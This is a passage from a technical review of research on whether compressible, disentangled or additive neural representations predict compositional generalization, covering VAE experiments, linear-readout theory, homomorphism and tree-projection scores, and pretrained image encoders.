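| Task | Can later steps merge intermediate values? | MR-Loop on longer chains | DR-Loop on longer chains |
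|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, M = 25, 30, 35, 40 or 50 | Yes | Succeeds for all five | Succeeds for several |
| Arithmetic, M = 11 | No | Succeeds | Fails |
| Arithmetic, M = 19 or 29 | No | Fails | Fails |
| Following links in a knowledge graph | No | Succeeds in all six versions | Succeeds in three of six |

Being able to forget intermediate values seems to make the arithmetic easier. But MR-Loop's results for M = 11 and the knowledge graph show that it isn't necessary, and it didn't guarantee success for DR-Loop. Liang and colleagues conclude that compressibility alone does not determine whether a network succeeds or which method it learns.

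This limited relationship doesn't show whether representations that are compressible in the sense of C(Z) generalize better, because merging 3 and 8 discards information, while a high C(Z) requires an expressive representation.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

SCAN, COGS and CFQ score a network's outputs, so they can show that it failed but not whether its representation was at fault. Lake and Baroni took one of their networks that had failed on "jump" and compared its internal states for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. This suggests that the encoder hadn't represented "jump" similarly to the other verbs, but it doesn't measure how many bits the whole representation would take to describe.

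The output format can also affect the score. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the logical notation in COGS greatly affected performance. A short program could translate between notations that express the same meanings, so the notations would differ little in description length. A low score may therefore reflect difficulty with the notation rather than with combining meanings.

Most of these tests also count an answer as wrong if any part of it is wrong. In Fu and Liu's best result on the SCAN length split, the model's outputs matched the correct pattern of repeated and changing actions at 92 per cent of positions, but only 23 per cent of the answers were completely correct.

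Correct answers can be just as uninformative about the rule inside the network. With M = 50, MR-Loop could solve longer arithmetic problems even though Liang and colleagues could recover the early intermediate values only weakly from its internal states. On the knowledge-graph task, MR-Loop kept updating the current item at one fixed position, while DR-Loop passed it along the sequence. The two networks could give the same correct answer using quite different representations, which a benchmark score would not distinguish.

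## Why can a model with neatly separated parts still fail on new combinations?

A wrong answer on a benchmark doesn't show which part of a network failed, but with image models, researchers can find out by checking where the encoder puts a picture of a new combination. If the representation is in the wrong place, the encoder has failed, and if it is in the right place, the readout has failed. Both failures occur in networks whose representations follow a simple pattern, and each violates a different premise of the argument from short descriptions.

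Most of the evidence concerns disentangled representations, in which each number depends on one attribute of the image. These representations have short descriptions because one small rule per attribute covers every combination. The studies below measured disentanglement with proxies rather than in bits.

### Squares on the right-hand side

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained variational autoencoders on dSprites and 3dShapes. These models reduce each image to ten numbers and redraw it from them. Some were trained with extra pressure to separate the attributes. The researchers scored disentanglement by predicting each attribute of the training images from the ten numbers. A model scores 1 if each number helps to predict only one attribute.

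In the easier of two tests on dSprites, they divided each of the five attributes into three ranges and withheld one of the 243 resulting combinations from training, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner. In the harder test, they withheld every image with a square in the right half, whatever the square's size, angle or height. The models still saw squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts on the right.

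All the models passed the easy test and failed the hard one, no matter how disentangled they were. On the hard test, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

The researchers then made the task more compositional. The model received two images and had to redraw one of them with a single attribute, such as the shape, taken from the other. On the easy test, the disentanglement score was 0.96, and the loss fell from 36.6 in training to 13.7 on the withheld images. On the hard test, the score was 0.71, and the loss rose from 50.1 in training to 346.1 on the withheld images.

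One of their models is a counterexample to the claim that a compressible representation is sufficient for compositional generalization. They removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true attributes as input. This representation is perfectly disentangled and correct for every combination, including the withheld ones. The decoder reached a lower loss than the other models but still failed to draw the withheld squares. The failure must come from the readout, as with the single network in Wiedemer and colleagues' sprite experiment.

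### Where the encoder puts a new combination

This result doesn't show whether encoders fail too. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined the encoders directly, using the two-image task and adding MPI3D, a data set of pictures of an object on a robot arm. The table shows results for one type of model. The errors measure the difference between the drawn image and the correct one, and are comparable only within a data set.

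| Data set | Withheld from training | Disentanglement | Error in training | Error on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares in the right half | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| 3dShapes | Pill shapes in half of the colours | 0.97 | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| 3dShapes | Some floor colours with some wall colours | 0.95 | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the arm's positions | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
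| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres on one background | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The representations of seen combinations formed a neat grid, with one place for each pair of values. But the encoder put withheld squares and pills in the wrong places, usually shifted towards combinations from training. It put withheld combinations in the right places for the floor and wall colours and for the MPI3D backgrounds.

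Two further experiments show that the decoder didn't cause the encoder's errors. In one, the researchers dropped the decoder and trained encoders to predict the true attributes. In the other, they trained a model on all of dSprites, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder on images without squares on the right. Both kinds of encoder still encoded the withheld combinations incorrectly.

*Lost in Latent Space* also reports scores for two versions of each model, but doesn't spell out how the versions compare. The first had a fixed place for each attribute, and the second learned which numbers to take from which image. The second version had a lower error on the withheld images in all eight comparisons, sometimes by very little, but it had the higher disentanglement score in only four. The score therefore didn't even predict which of two similar models would do better.

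### Attributes that share pixels

Montero and colleagues say the pattern depends on whether the attributes interact. A network can learn floor colour and wall colour separately because they affect different pixels, but it has to learn how shape and position combine because they jointly determine the same pixels. In their view, the models learned to link images to attributes without learning how the attributes produce an image.

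The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive, because coverage also differed. Each affected floor colour still appeared with about three-quarters of the wall colours, while the pill appeared in only half of the object colours. The MPI3D result is harder to explain by coverage, because cylinders and spheres appeared with only two of the three backgrounds and the models still handled the missing combinations.

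Interaction doesn't always lead to failure either. In another data set, each picture showed a single circle that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, two attributes that also affect the same pixels. The loss rose only from 116 to 158 when the withheld circles were in the middle of the picture, but from 114 to 4,313 when they were in a corner. The middle has training examples on all sides, so the network can fill the gap by interpolation. Interpolation stopped working when there were two shapes and only one of them was missing from the middle.

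*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* objects that Montero and colleagues studied only a few kinds of architecture and withheld only a corner of the combinations, so a test image could share all but one of its relevant attributes with a training image. The first objection is fair, although the encoders trained on true attributes partly answer it. The second would matter more if the models had passed, but they failed even this fairly lenient test. According to *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), the early successes of disentangled models did not extend to harder tests. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship unclear and treats interacting attributes as the hard case.

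### How well do simple readouts generalize?

Even if the decoder fails to redraw an image, the representation could be useful for simpler tasks. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, therefore trained linear readouts to predict each attribute. They compared two kinds of VAE against emergent-language models, in which the encoder produces a message of discrete symbols and the decoder redraws the image from it. The images came from dSprites and from MPI3D, which supplied about a million real photographs. The encoders trained without labels on a random tenth of the images. The readouts then trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled images and were tested on the other nine-tenths.

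Both kinds of VAE have a setting, β, that is meant to increase disentanglement. Raising β increased the disentanglement scores, especially on dSprites, but the readouts generalized worse. Generalization was usually best with β at zero, which removes the pressure to disentangle. None of the four disentanglement scores correlated positively with generalization on dSprites. For the emergent languages, the correlation between topographic similarity and generalization was below 0.5 on both data sets.

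A higher β also limits how much information the ten numbers carry about the image, so the readouts may have done worse because details were missing. That kind of compression doesn't raise C(Z).

The emergent-language models generalized best, particularly when labels were scarce, but their languages were not economical. Seven symbols from an alphabet of 100 could name every attribute value of an MPI3D image in a fixed order, but the models didn't learn to do this. Identifying one of the million images takes about 20 bits, while the messages had room for 56 to 108 bits, and more room generally helped.

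Performance also depended on which layer the readout used. Linear readouts did poorly on the messages themselves and well on the layer after the decoder had processed them. Even in the VAEs, the ten disentangled numbers were not the best layer to read from. A score for one layer may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a readout works on another.

This test was much easier for the encoder than the one with missing squares, because about 3,000 of the 18,000 training images in a random tenth of dSprites show a square in the right half. Xu and colleagues' results are evidence against using disentanglement scores to predict generalization on a random split, but they don't establish whether the scores predict generalization when a whole block of combinations is missing from training.

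### A readout that can only add

Montero and colleagues' decoder shows that a readout can fail even with a perfect representation, but it doesn't show why. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, explain one way this happens. They study models in which the representation is fixed and only a linear readout learns. They call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

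A readout trained in the usual way answers with a weighted sum of similarities to the training items:

f(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x, x_i)

Here x_i is a training item, a_i is its learned weight, and k is the similarity. With two parts, k has three possible values: k_0 if the inputs share nothing, k_1 if they share one part, and k_2 if they share both. Suppose that red squares are missing from training. We can work out the answer for a red square as follows:

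1. No training item shares both parts with it, so k_2 never occurs in the sum.
2. Its similarity to any training item is therefore k_0, plus (k_1 − k_0) if the item is red, plus (k_1 − k_0) if the item is a square.
3. Adding this up over the training items gives f(red, square) = constant + u(red) + v(square). The value u(red) is (k_1 − k_0) times the summed weights of all red training items, and v(square) is the same for squares.

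A training item also matches itself, which adds a separate term for that exact combination. This term lets the model fit any training answers, but it is absent for new combinations, where the model can only add a value for the colour to a value for the shape. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove more generally that, for any number of parts, the model adds up a value for every part and every group of parts that occurred together in training.

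The model can in principle solve a task in which each object's price is a price for its colour plus a price for its shape. It can't learn to judge whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose that A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. Training shows that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E, E matches F, and B doesn't match E. The correct answers for four new pairs follow by logic:

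| New pair | Correct answer | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | Same, so positive | u(A) + v(C) |
| D, F | Same, so positive | u(D) + v(F) |
| A, F | Different, so negative | u(A) + v(F) |
| D, C | Different, so negative | u(D) + v(C) |

The outputs for the two matching pairs add up to u(A) + u(D) + v(C) + v(F), which must be positive if both answers are correct. The outputs for the other two pairs add up to the same total, which must be negative if those answers are correct. At least one of the four answers must therefore be wrong, however long the model trains.

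The correct rule is very short, requiring six bits to record each item's group and a line of code to compare the groups. The representation is also as orderly as it could be. The model fails because of the form of the readout.

The proof covers only fixed representations. *The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by Lippl and Stachenfeld, reports that networks can generalize on this task when they change their representation during training.

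### Failing on tasks that addition can solve

Even if a sum of values would give the right answer, training may not find those values. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways the training data can cause this.

The paper calls one such failure a memorization leak. Suppose that the parts have hidden values from −4 to 4, the answer is the sum of two values, and training includes every pair that contains a 0. Readouts trained in the usual way spread their weights over everything that helps to fit the data. In the paper's example, each single part accounts for 0.4 of the representation and the exact pair for 0.2. The readout then stores two-thirds of each training answer under the nonzero part and one-third under the pair. For a new pair, the pair's share is missing, so the model gives only two-thirds of the correct answer, such as 2.67 instead of 4 for 3 + 1.

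The general formula for the shrinkage is

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share of each single part and p is the number of values that occur in training with every possible partner. With S = 0.4, raising p from 1 to 5 raises m from 0.67 to 0.91, which is another way in which coverage helps. If S is only 0.1 and p is 1, m falls to 0.11. In very deep networks with random ReLU layers, S approaches zero, and the readout becomes a look-up table. (A constant shrinkage doesn't change the sign of an answer, so it would do no harm in a task that only asks whether the sum is positive.)

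The other failure is a shortcut. Suppose that every colour and every shape belongs to category 1 or category 2, and a cue tells the model which attribute counts:

| Colour's category | Shape's category | Answer if colour counts | Answer if shape counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 (withheld) | 2 | 1 |

When colour counts, the answer is 1 in two of the three training rows, and when shape counts, it is 2 in two of the three. A readout can therefore answer from the cue alone and memorize the exceptions. It then gets every withheld case wrong, because the correct answers there are the opposite of those the shortcut gives.

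In Lippl and Stachenfeld's calculations, each model got either all or none of the withheld cases right. When the whole last row was missing from training, a model succeeded only if its representation encoded pairs of parts strongly relative to single parts, which depended on the network's depth and type of nonlinearity. When training included part of the row, so that the cue predicted only nine-sixteenths of the answers, many more models succeeded. A compression score would probably miss these differences between representations, because changing the depth or nonlinearity in a program that generates a random network takes only a few bits.

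Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on pairs of images. On the addition task, networks that read two handwritten digits gave answers that were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts. The answers improved with more training combinations. They also improved with more space between the digits, because widening the space between the digits made the network represent them more separately. Networks trained on photographs showed the same pattern with more noise. On the task with the cue, the networks did better than chance when training included part of the last row and worse than chance when it included none of it. These tests support the theory on tasks that addition can solve, but the match is qualitative, and they did not test very large models.

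### A short description is not a short procedure

A short rule can summarize a network's representations of all the inputs it has seen even if the network doesn't use that rule. Similarly, someone who has memorized the multiplication table up to ten can give a hundred answers that multiplication summarizes, and may still not know 12 × 13. C(Z) depends only on the table of representations, not on how the network gets from pixels to a row or from a row to an answer. An encoder could use separate detectors for squares in each part of the left half, and its rows would look as orderly as if it had one detector that worked everywhere.

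A defender of compression scores could reply that the score should cover all combinations, including the withheld ones, and would then have caught the encoder failures. Suppose that, on the grid of 961 objects, the encoder represents the 765 training objects correctly but gives each of the 196 withheld objects the right colour and an arbitrary shape. C^L is about 25 when computed from the training objects alone. Over the whole grid, each arbitrary shape takes about five more bits to record. These roughly 970 extra bits lower C^L to about 7, compared with 31 for a correct encoder, which makes the failure obvious.

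But an error that follows a rule would barely change the score. If the encoder always replaced a withheld shape with the next one, C^L would be about 29, as it is for the dictionary with the exception. Montero and colleagues' disentangled models made somewhat similar errors when they replaced squares with the most similar familiar shape. Their representations of withheld images were also more scattered, which would take extra bits to describe, so a real score would probably fall in between.

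Scoring every combination wouldn't catch readout failures. The decoder that received the true attributes had a perfect representation of every image, as did the readouts in Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory. Xu and colleagues calculated their proxies for both the training and held-out images and got similar results, so including the new combinations would not have made those scores better predictors.

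The larger problem is that the score is no longer a prediction, because computing it requires images of the new combinations, and C^L also requires their true attributes. With both, we could run the network and count its mistakes. C(Z) still has some advantage, because it needs no labels and we could use it to detect a problem with an encoder before training a readout. But we can't score every combination when there are trillions. A random sample of 50 would almost certainly reveal an encoder that misplaces one combination in ten but miss an encoder that misplaces one in 10,000.

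A compromise would be to withhold several blocks of combinations, compute the score on some of them and test the network on the others. This keeps the score separate from the test, but it only works if the encoder tends to fail on both sets for the same reason. The 3dShapes results suggest it may not, since the same kind of model placed new pairs of floor and wall colours correctly but misplaced pills in new colours.

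## Does structure measured inside trained networks predict which ones generalize?

Networks with more orderly representations might do better on new combinations on average, even though a network can have neatly separated parts and still fail. Three studies tested this by scoring the vectors inside trained networks for structure and comparing the scores with accuracy on new combinations, and all three found a positive relationship. None measured description length, and in all three, differences in training could explain at least part of the relationship.

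### An error score for combining words

A homomorphism is a function that preserves an operation. The logarithm is one, because log(xy) = log x + log y, so multiplying the inputs corresponds to adding the outputs. An and Du ask whether a language model's vectors have this property, so that joining two expressions corresponds to some regular way of combining their vectors. Their homomorphism error is the average of

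d(Φ(e_1 ∘ e_2), Φ(e_1) ⋆ Φ(e_2))

over pairs of expressions from the training data. Here Φ(e) is the vector for an expression at one layer, ∘ joins two expressions, and d is the mean squared difference. The function ⋆ learns to predict the vector for the whole from the vectors for the parts. The score resembles Andreas's tree reconstruction error, except that the researcher doesn't fix the combining rule in advance. An and Du train a linear, a bilinear and a small neural version of ⋆ and average their errors.

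The experiments used small Transformers trained from scratch on commands like those in SCAN, with five runs per condition. Modifier error measures how the networks combine an action with "twice" or "thrice", and sequence error measures how they join actions with "then". The test commands contained 5 to 12 action words. In the main experiment, the training commands contained at most two action words, along with up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" at random positions. The test commands had no meaningless words.

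| Training condition | Accuracy on test commands | Modifier error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 layers | About 40–60%, hardly affected by depth | Hardly affected by depth |
| One action word per command | 35–47% | 0.015–0.018 |
| Up to two, three or four action words | 40–60% | 0.005–0.007 |
| No noise words | About 47% | About 0.002 |
| 15 noise words | About 42% | About 0.012 |

An and Du averaged accuracy and modifier error at each of 16 noise levels and fitted a quadratic curve to the averages. The curve accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.73). Its flexibility alone does not explain this fit, because a quadratic curve fitted to 16 random points would have an R² of only about 0.13 on average.

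It is much weaker evidence about individual networks. If random differences between runs explain the remaining 27 per cent, the same curve would have an R² of only about 0.35 for single runs. It also doesn't show whether networks with lower error generalize better when the amount of training noise is the same. Noise could raise the error and lower the accuracy separately. Noise may even raise the error directly, because the pairs come from the training commands, where noise words surround the meaningful ones.

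Accuracy also fell only slightly, by about five percentage points. The test commands were much longer than the training commands, so the main difficulty was probably length rather than new pairings of words. A long command is mostly a series of short ones joined by "then", yet sequence error stayed about the same at every noise level.

The error values may not be comparable between experiments either. Four-layer networks trained without noise on up to two action words had a modifier error of 0.005 to 0.007 in one experiment and about 0.002 in another.

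### An average that any network can match

A more basic problem is how An and Du define the vector for a phrase. For "jump twice", they take the vectors for "jump" and "twice" and average them:

h(jump twice) = ½ [h(jump) + h(twice)]

In the version of the score used as a training penalty, ⋆ receives both vectors on the right. A linear function can add any two vectors and halve the result, so any network, even an untrained one, could reach zero error. Any remaining error would come from versions of ⋆ that can't compute an average exactly or haven't finished learning to do so.

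Their general definition of modifier error avoids this by using a separate ⋆ for each modifier and giving it only the vector for "jump". This ⋆ must predict the vector for "twice", so the error measures how much that vector varies in ways that "jump" doesn't predict. This variation is a real property of a network, but it doesn't show whether the network has combined the two meanings correctly.

An and Du also tested the causal claim by adding modifier error to the training loss as a penalty. They compared each penalized network with an ordinary network that had the same noise level and random starting point. The penalty reduced modifier error (p = 0.00011) and sequence error (p = 0.001) and raised accuracy on the long commands (p = 0.023).

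This is better evidence than the correlation, because the two groups differed only in the penalty. But a p-value doesn't measure the size of the improvement. With five pairs, p = 0.023 means that the average gain was about 1.6 times the gains' standard deviation. If that standard deviation were half a percentage point, an average gain of 0.8 points would produce this p-value.

The experiment also doesn't show why accuracy rose. A network can reduce a squared error by shrinking all its vectors, since halving them cuts the error to a quarter, and smaller vectors might help with noisy data for reasons unrelated to combining words. One control would be to apply the same penalty to randomly paired words, and another would be to penalize only the size of the vectors. Both would be quick to run, as all of An and Du's experiments together took about 30 minutes on a laptop chip.

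### How tree-like is the computation?

A network that followed the grammar of "red apples are delicious" would first build a meaning for "red apples" and then combine it with the rest. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, measure how closely a Transformer's computation resembles this. If the resemblance is close, the vector for "red apples" should be nearly the same in every sentence. Their method has four steps:

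1. For each phrase in a sentence, add up the Transformer's final vectors for its words.
2. Compute the vectors again, but after a chosen layer prevent the network from using words outside the phrase.
3. Measure the difference between the two results.
4. Divide the sentence into a binary tree of phrases, choosing each division to keep these differences small.

The tree score is the average total difference for random trees minus the total for the chosen tree. Without this subtraction, a network that ignored context completely would get the best possible score, because all its phrases would be independent of their surroundings.

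Murty and colleagues prove that the smallest possible total limits the error of the tree-structured network that best approximates the Transformer. But the proof allows that network to be large enough to store a separate vector for every phrase. If a Transformer gave "nest egg" a vector unrelated to those for "nest" and "egg", the phrase would still count as perfectly tree-like, provided its vector was the same in every sentence. The tree score measures independence from context, which a short combining rule would produce, but so could a very long list of special cases.

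To compare the score with generalization, they trained a four-layer encoder five times each on COGS and GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography with only 434 training examples. They saved each network about 100 times during training and calculated rank correlations across all the saved versions. On both data sets, accuracy on withheld combinations correlated more strongly with the tree score than with accuracy on familiar kinds of item. They left out a third data set because accuracy on familiar items already predicted generalization perfectly there.

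The correlations were all significant (p < 0.001), but the p-values overstate the evidence because successive versions of one network are not independent. Training time could also produce a correlation by itself, since on COGS both the tree score and the accuracy on withheld combinations rose during training.

Accuracy on familiar items is also an easy baseline to beat once it levels off near 100 per cent. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) proposes that Transformers can continue to improve at hierarchical generalization long after that point. If so, many quantities that keep changing during training, perhaps including the number of training steps, would predict generalization better than this accuracy does.

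The GeoQuery result is harder to explain this way. In Murty and colleagues' experiments, all but one of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training, the exception being the four-layer encoder on GeoQuery. But the trees found on GeoQuery matched the true grammar poorly, scoring 48.0 out of 100, while always splitting off the first word would have scored 69.7. On COGS, the corresponding scores were 75.6 and 75.2. Murty and colleagues also used the true grammar to choose the layer in step 2, so the score did not come from the network alone.

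One proposed use of the score is to choose the most tree-like of several saved versions that have similar accuracy on familiar items. This would be valuable for COGS, where runs of the same design can differ in accuracy by several percentage points on withheld combinations. Correlations across all saved versions don't test this proposal, though. Testing it would require comparing finished networks, and five per data set are too few.

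### Why stable readouts need right angles

Uselis and colleagues start from the other end by asking what a representation must be like if linear readouts are to generalize from it. They set three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: for every combination, some vector exists that the readout would classify as that combination.
- *Transferability*: a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations classifies all the others correctly too.
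- *Stability*: retraining the readout on another permitted set doesn't change the probabilities it assigns.

The permitted sets may contain just over half of all combinations. Alternatively, they may contain one combination and those that differ from it in a single attribute. With two colours and two shapes, both rules permit any three of the four objects. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

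1. If training continues long enough, the readout places the boundary between red and blue as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides.
2. If the red square is missing, the red circle is the only red example, so it determines how far the boundary is from the red side. If the red circle is missing, the red square does.
3. Stability requires the same boundary in both cases, so the two red objects must be equally far from it. The same applies to the two blue objects.
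4. Changing the shape therefore moves an object parallel to the colour boundary, and changing the colour moves it parallel to the shape boundary. Together with the rule for placing the boundary, this means that the four objects must form a rectangle.

In a rectangle, each object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and colour changes are at right angles to shape changes. The table shows what can go wrong without right angles. In both columns, each object's row is exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

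| Object | With right angles | Without right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red circle | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| Red square, withheld | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) |

In both columns, the best boundary for the three training objects is at 1 on the first number, with red above and blue below. With right angles, the red square's first number is 2, so the readout correctly answers "red". Without right angles, its first number is −1, so the readout answers "blue".

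The theorem makes this structure necessary under its assumptions, but it doesn't imply that a representation with some of the structure will generalize. Uselis and colleagues also state the converse for attributes with two values, that exact sums with right angles are sufficient for a linear readout. The pattern has to hold for every combination, including those missing from the readout's training, so the converse doesn't apply when an encoder misplaces new combinations, as Montero and colleagues' encoders did with squares.

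### Comparing pretrained image encoders

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close existing encoders come to this pattern. They tested several versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, and DINO, which learned from images alone. For each attribute value, they averaged the rows of all images with that value. They tried to reconstruct each image's row by adding the averages for that image's attribute values. An R² of 1 would mean the sums reproduce the rows exactly.

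The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained one. They also represented different attributes in nearly perpendicular directions. The average similarity between these directions was about 0.1, where zero is a right angle, compared with 0.32 for the untrained encoder. Since the sums leave about half of the variation unexplained, none of these encoders fully satisfies the theorem's conclusion.

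To test generalization, the researchers trained linear readouts on a random 10 per cent of all combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. Encoders with a higher R² had higher accuracy on dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, a set of computer-generated pictures of animals. The relationship held when they changed the share of combinations used for training, and when they took the readouts directly from the text encoders, using phrases like "a photo of a cat".

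This is the strongest of the three results because it compares many separately trained encoders rather than saved versions of a few networks. According to Uselis and colleagues, a related study by Abbasi and colleagues (2024) similarly found that CLIP models with more disentangled representations were more accurate on unusual pairings of attributes and objects.

Still, there are three reasons for caution:

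- The test combinations were a random sample. When a readout trains on a tenth of the combinations of six attributes, as on dSprites, it will usually have seen most pairs of values together. The test is therefore much easier than one that withholds a whole block.
- The score wasn't separate from the test. The averages used rows from the whole data set, and Uselis and colleagues computed R² only along the directions used by the trained readouts. The same readouts therefore affected both the score and the accuracy.
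- Some encoders may simply be better. If an encoder barely registers the angle of a shape, sums of averages will explain its rows poorly, and a readout will get the angle wrong even for familiar combinations. Comparing R² with the *drop* in accuracy from familiar to new combinations would separate this from a failure to combine.

Broad training data could also produce both the structure and the accuracy. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, by the same three researchers, reports that accuracy on unseen combinations dropped by 27 to 95 per cent when the training data was not very varied. Encoders like CLIP and DINO differ in their training data as well as in their structure, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

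### What an R² of 0.5 is worth in bits

Uselis and colleagues' score is the closest of the three to a description length, because a sum of vectors is a short rule. For the grid of 961 objects, we can estimate how many bits it would save. Suppose that each row has 100 numbers and that each number takes eight bits to store. The full table then takes 768,800 bits, while 31 colour vectors and 31 shape vectors take 49,600. The program also has to correct whatever the sums get wrong. If the errors follow a normal distribution, knowing the sum saves

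½ log2(1 / (1 − R²))

bits per number. At an R² of 0.5, this is half a bit.

| R² | Bits for the vectors and corrections | C^L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 770,000 | 1 |
| 0.9 | About 659,000 | About 1.2 |
| 0.99 | About 499,000 | About 1.5 |
| 1 | 49,600 | About 15.5 |

At an R² of 0.5, storing the vectors takes slightly more bits than they save, so the shortest program would list the table. More images would spread those bits over more rows, but C^L would still not rise above 1.07. Differences in structure that go with clear differences in accuracy might therefore barely change a compression score for the whole layer.

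This happens because C^L counts every detail in the row, including details unrelated to the attributes. Uselis and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding directions that the readouts don't use. A compression score could do the same, but it would then depend on the task as well as the representation.

### A direct test is still missing

Elmoznino and colleagues proposed to measure C(Z) for many models and correlate it with their accuracy on new combinations. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, or to have run a similar test with another true description length of a network's activations. Several recent papers come close, but they compress something else:

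- *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses prequential coding to encode labels, given the inputs. It states explicitly that its measure is not about information in the representation.
- *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the description length of the final predictor from the area between the learning curve and its final height.
- *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a quantity derived from the prequential code length is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The bound assumes a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training method is likely to produce.
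- *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* scores the structure of data. It suggests ordering training examples so that each step introduces more of this structure, and leaves it to later work to test whether that produces more reusable representations.

C(Z) is hard to measure partly because its parts have to be found by search. The training objective that Elmoznino and colleagues sketch for this search directly shortens only two of the four components of the total description length, by keeping the sentences probable and the reconstructions accurate. To keep the language and the semantics function short, they would rely on networks' natural tendency to find simple solutions, or on extra penalties. If neither worked well, a representation with a short rule could get a low score because the search had found a long one.

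C^L would be easier to measure because data sets such as dSprites and MPI3D come with known attributes. Researchers could calculate it for the encoders that Uselis and colleagues used and check whether it predicts accuracy better than R² does. Elmoznino and colleagues call for comparisons with scores based on reconstruction and concede that scores with a fixed linear rule may be more stable because they involve fewer choices. A convincing test would have to leave the withheld combinations out of the score and account for accuracy on familiar ones.

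### Why did these studies find a link?

Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no relationship between compositionality scores and generalization in emergent languages. The positive studies share some features that might explain the difference. They take at least some of the parts from outside, mostly limit how those parts can combine, and each examine one broad family of models.

| Study | Parts | Combining rule | Main difference between the networks |
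|---|---|---|---|
| An and Du | Words | Learned, but the target is an average | Noise in the training data |
| Murty and colleagues | Words, grouped by a search | Anything that follows a binary tree | Time spent in training |
| Uselis and colleagues | Known attributes | Addition | Design, training data and training method |
| Chaabouni and colleagues | Known attributes | For example, one symbol position per attribute | Random starting point |

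Specifying the parts in advance can't explain the positive results, because Chaabouni and colleagues also used known attributes. Restricting the rule that combines the parts can't explain them alone either, since positional disentanglement is stricter than any rule in the positive studies. Whether the rule suits the readout may matter more. A linear readout computes weighted sums, so it makes sense that representations built by addition work well with it. A recurrent receiver can also decode messages in which several symbols depend on each other, so a score that penalizes such messages may be a poor predictor of how well the receiver generalizes.

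The results may also differ because the studies compared different kinds of networks (last column). Chaabouni and colleagues compared networks that had the same design and data and had all learned the training set almost perfectly. The positive studies compared networks that differed in ways that could affect both structure and accuracy. Conklin found a similar pattern in emergent languages. More regular languages did better early in training, but the relationship later faded.

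However, when Xu and colleagues increased the pressure to disentangle, disentanglement scores rose but generalization got worse. A correlation across training conditions may therefore depend on which condition researchers vary, since noise happened to both raise homomorphism error and lower accuracy.

Another possible explanation for Uselis and colleagues' result is that they froze each encoder and trained new readouts on a small sample of combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues did much the same when they froze their senders and trained new receivers, and they also found strong correlations, up to about 0.8, between compositionality and accuracy on new combinations. The correlation was missing only for the original receivers, which had developed the language together with the senders. An orderly representation may therefore matter most when a new readout has to learn it from limited data,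 and much less when the encoder and readout have adapted to each other throughout training.
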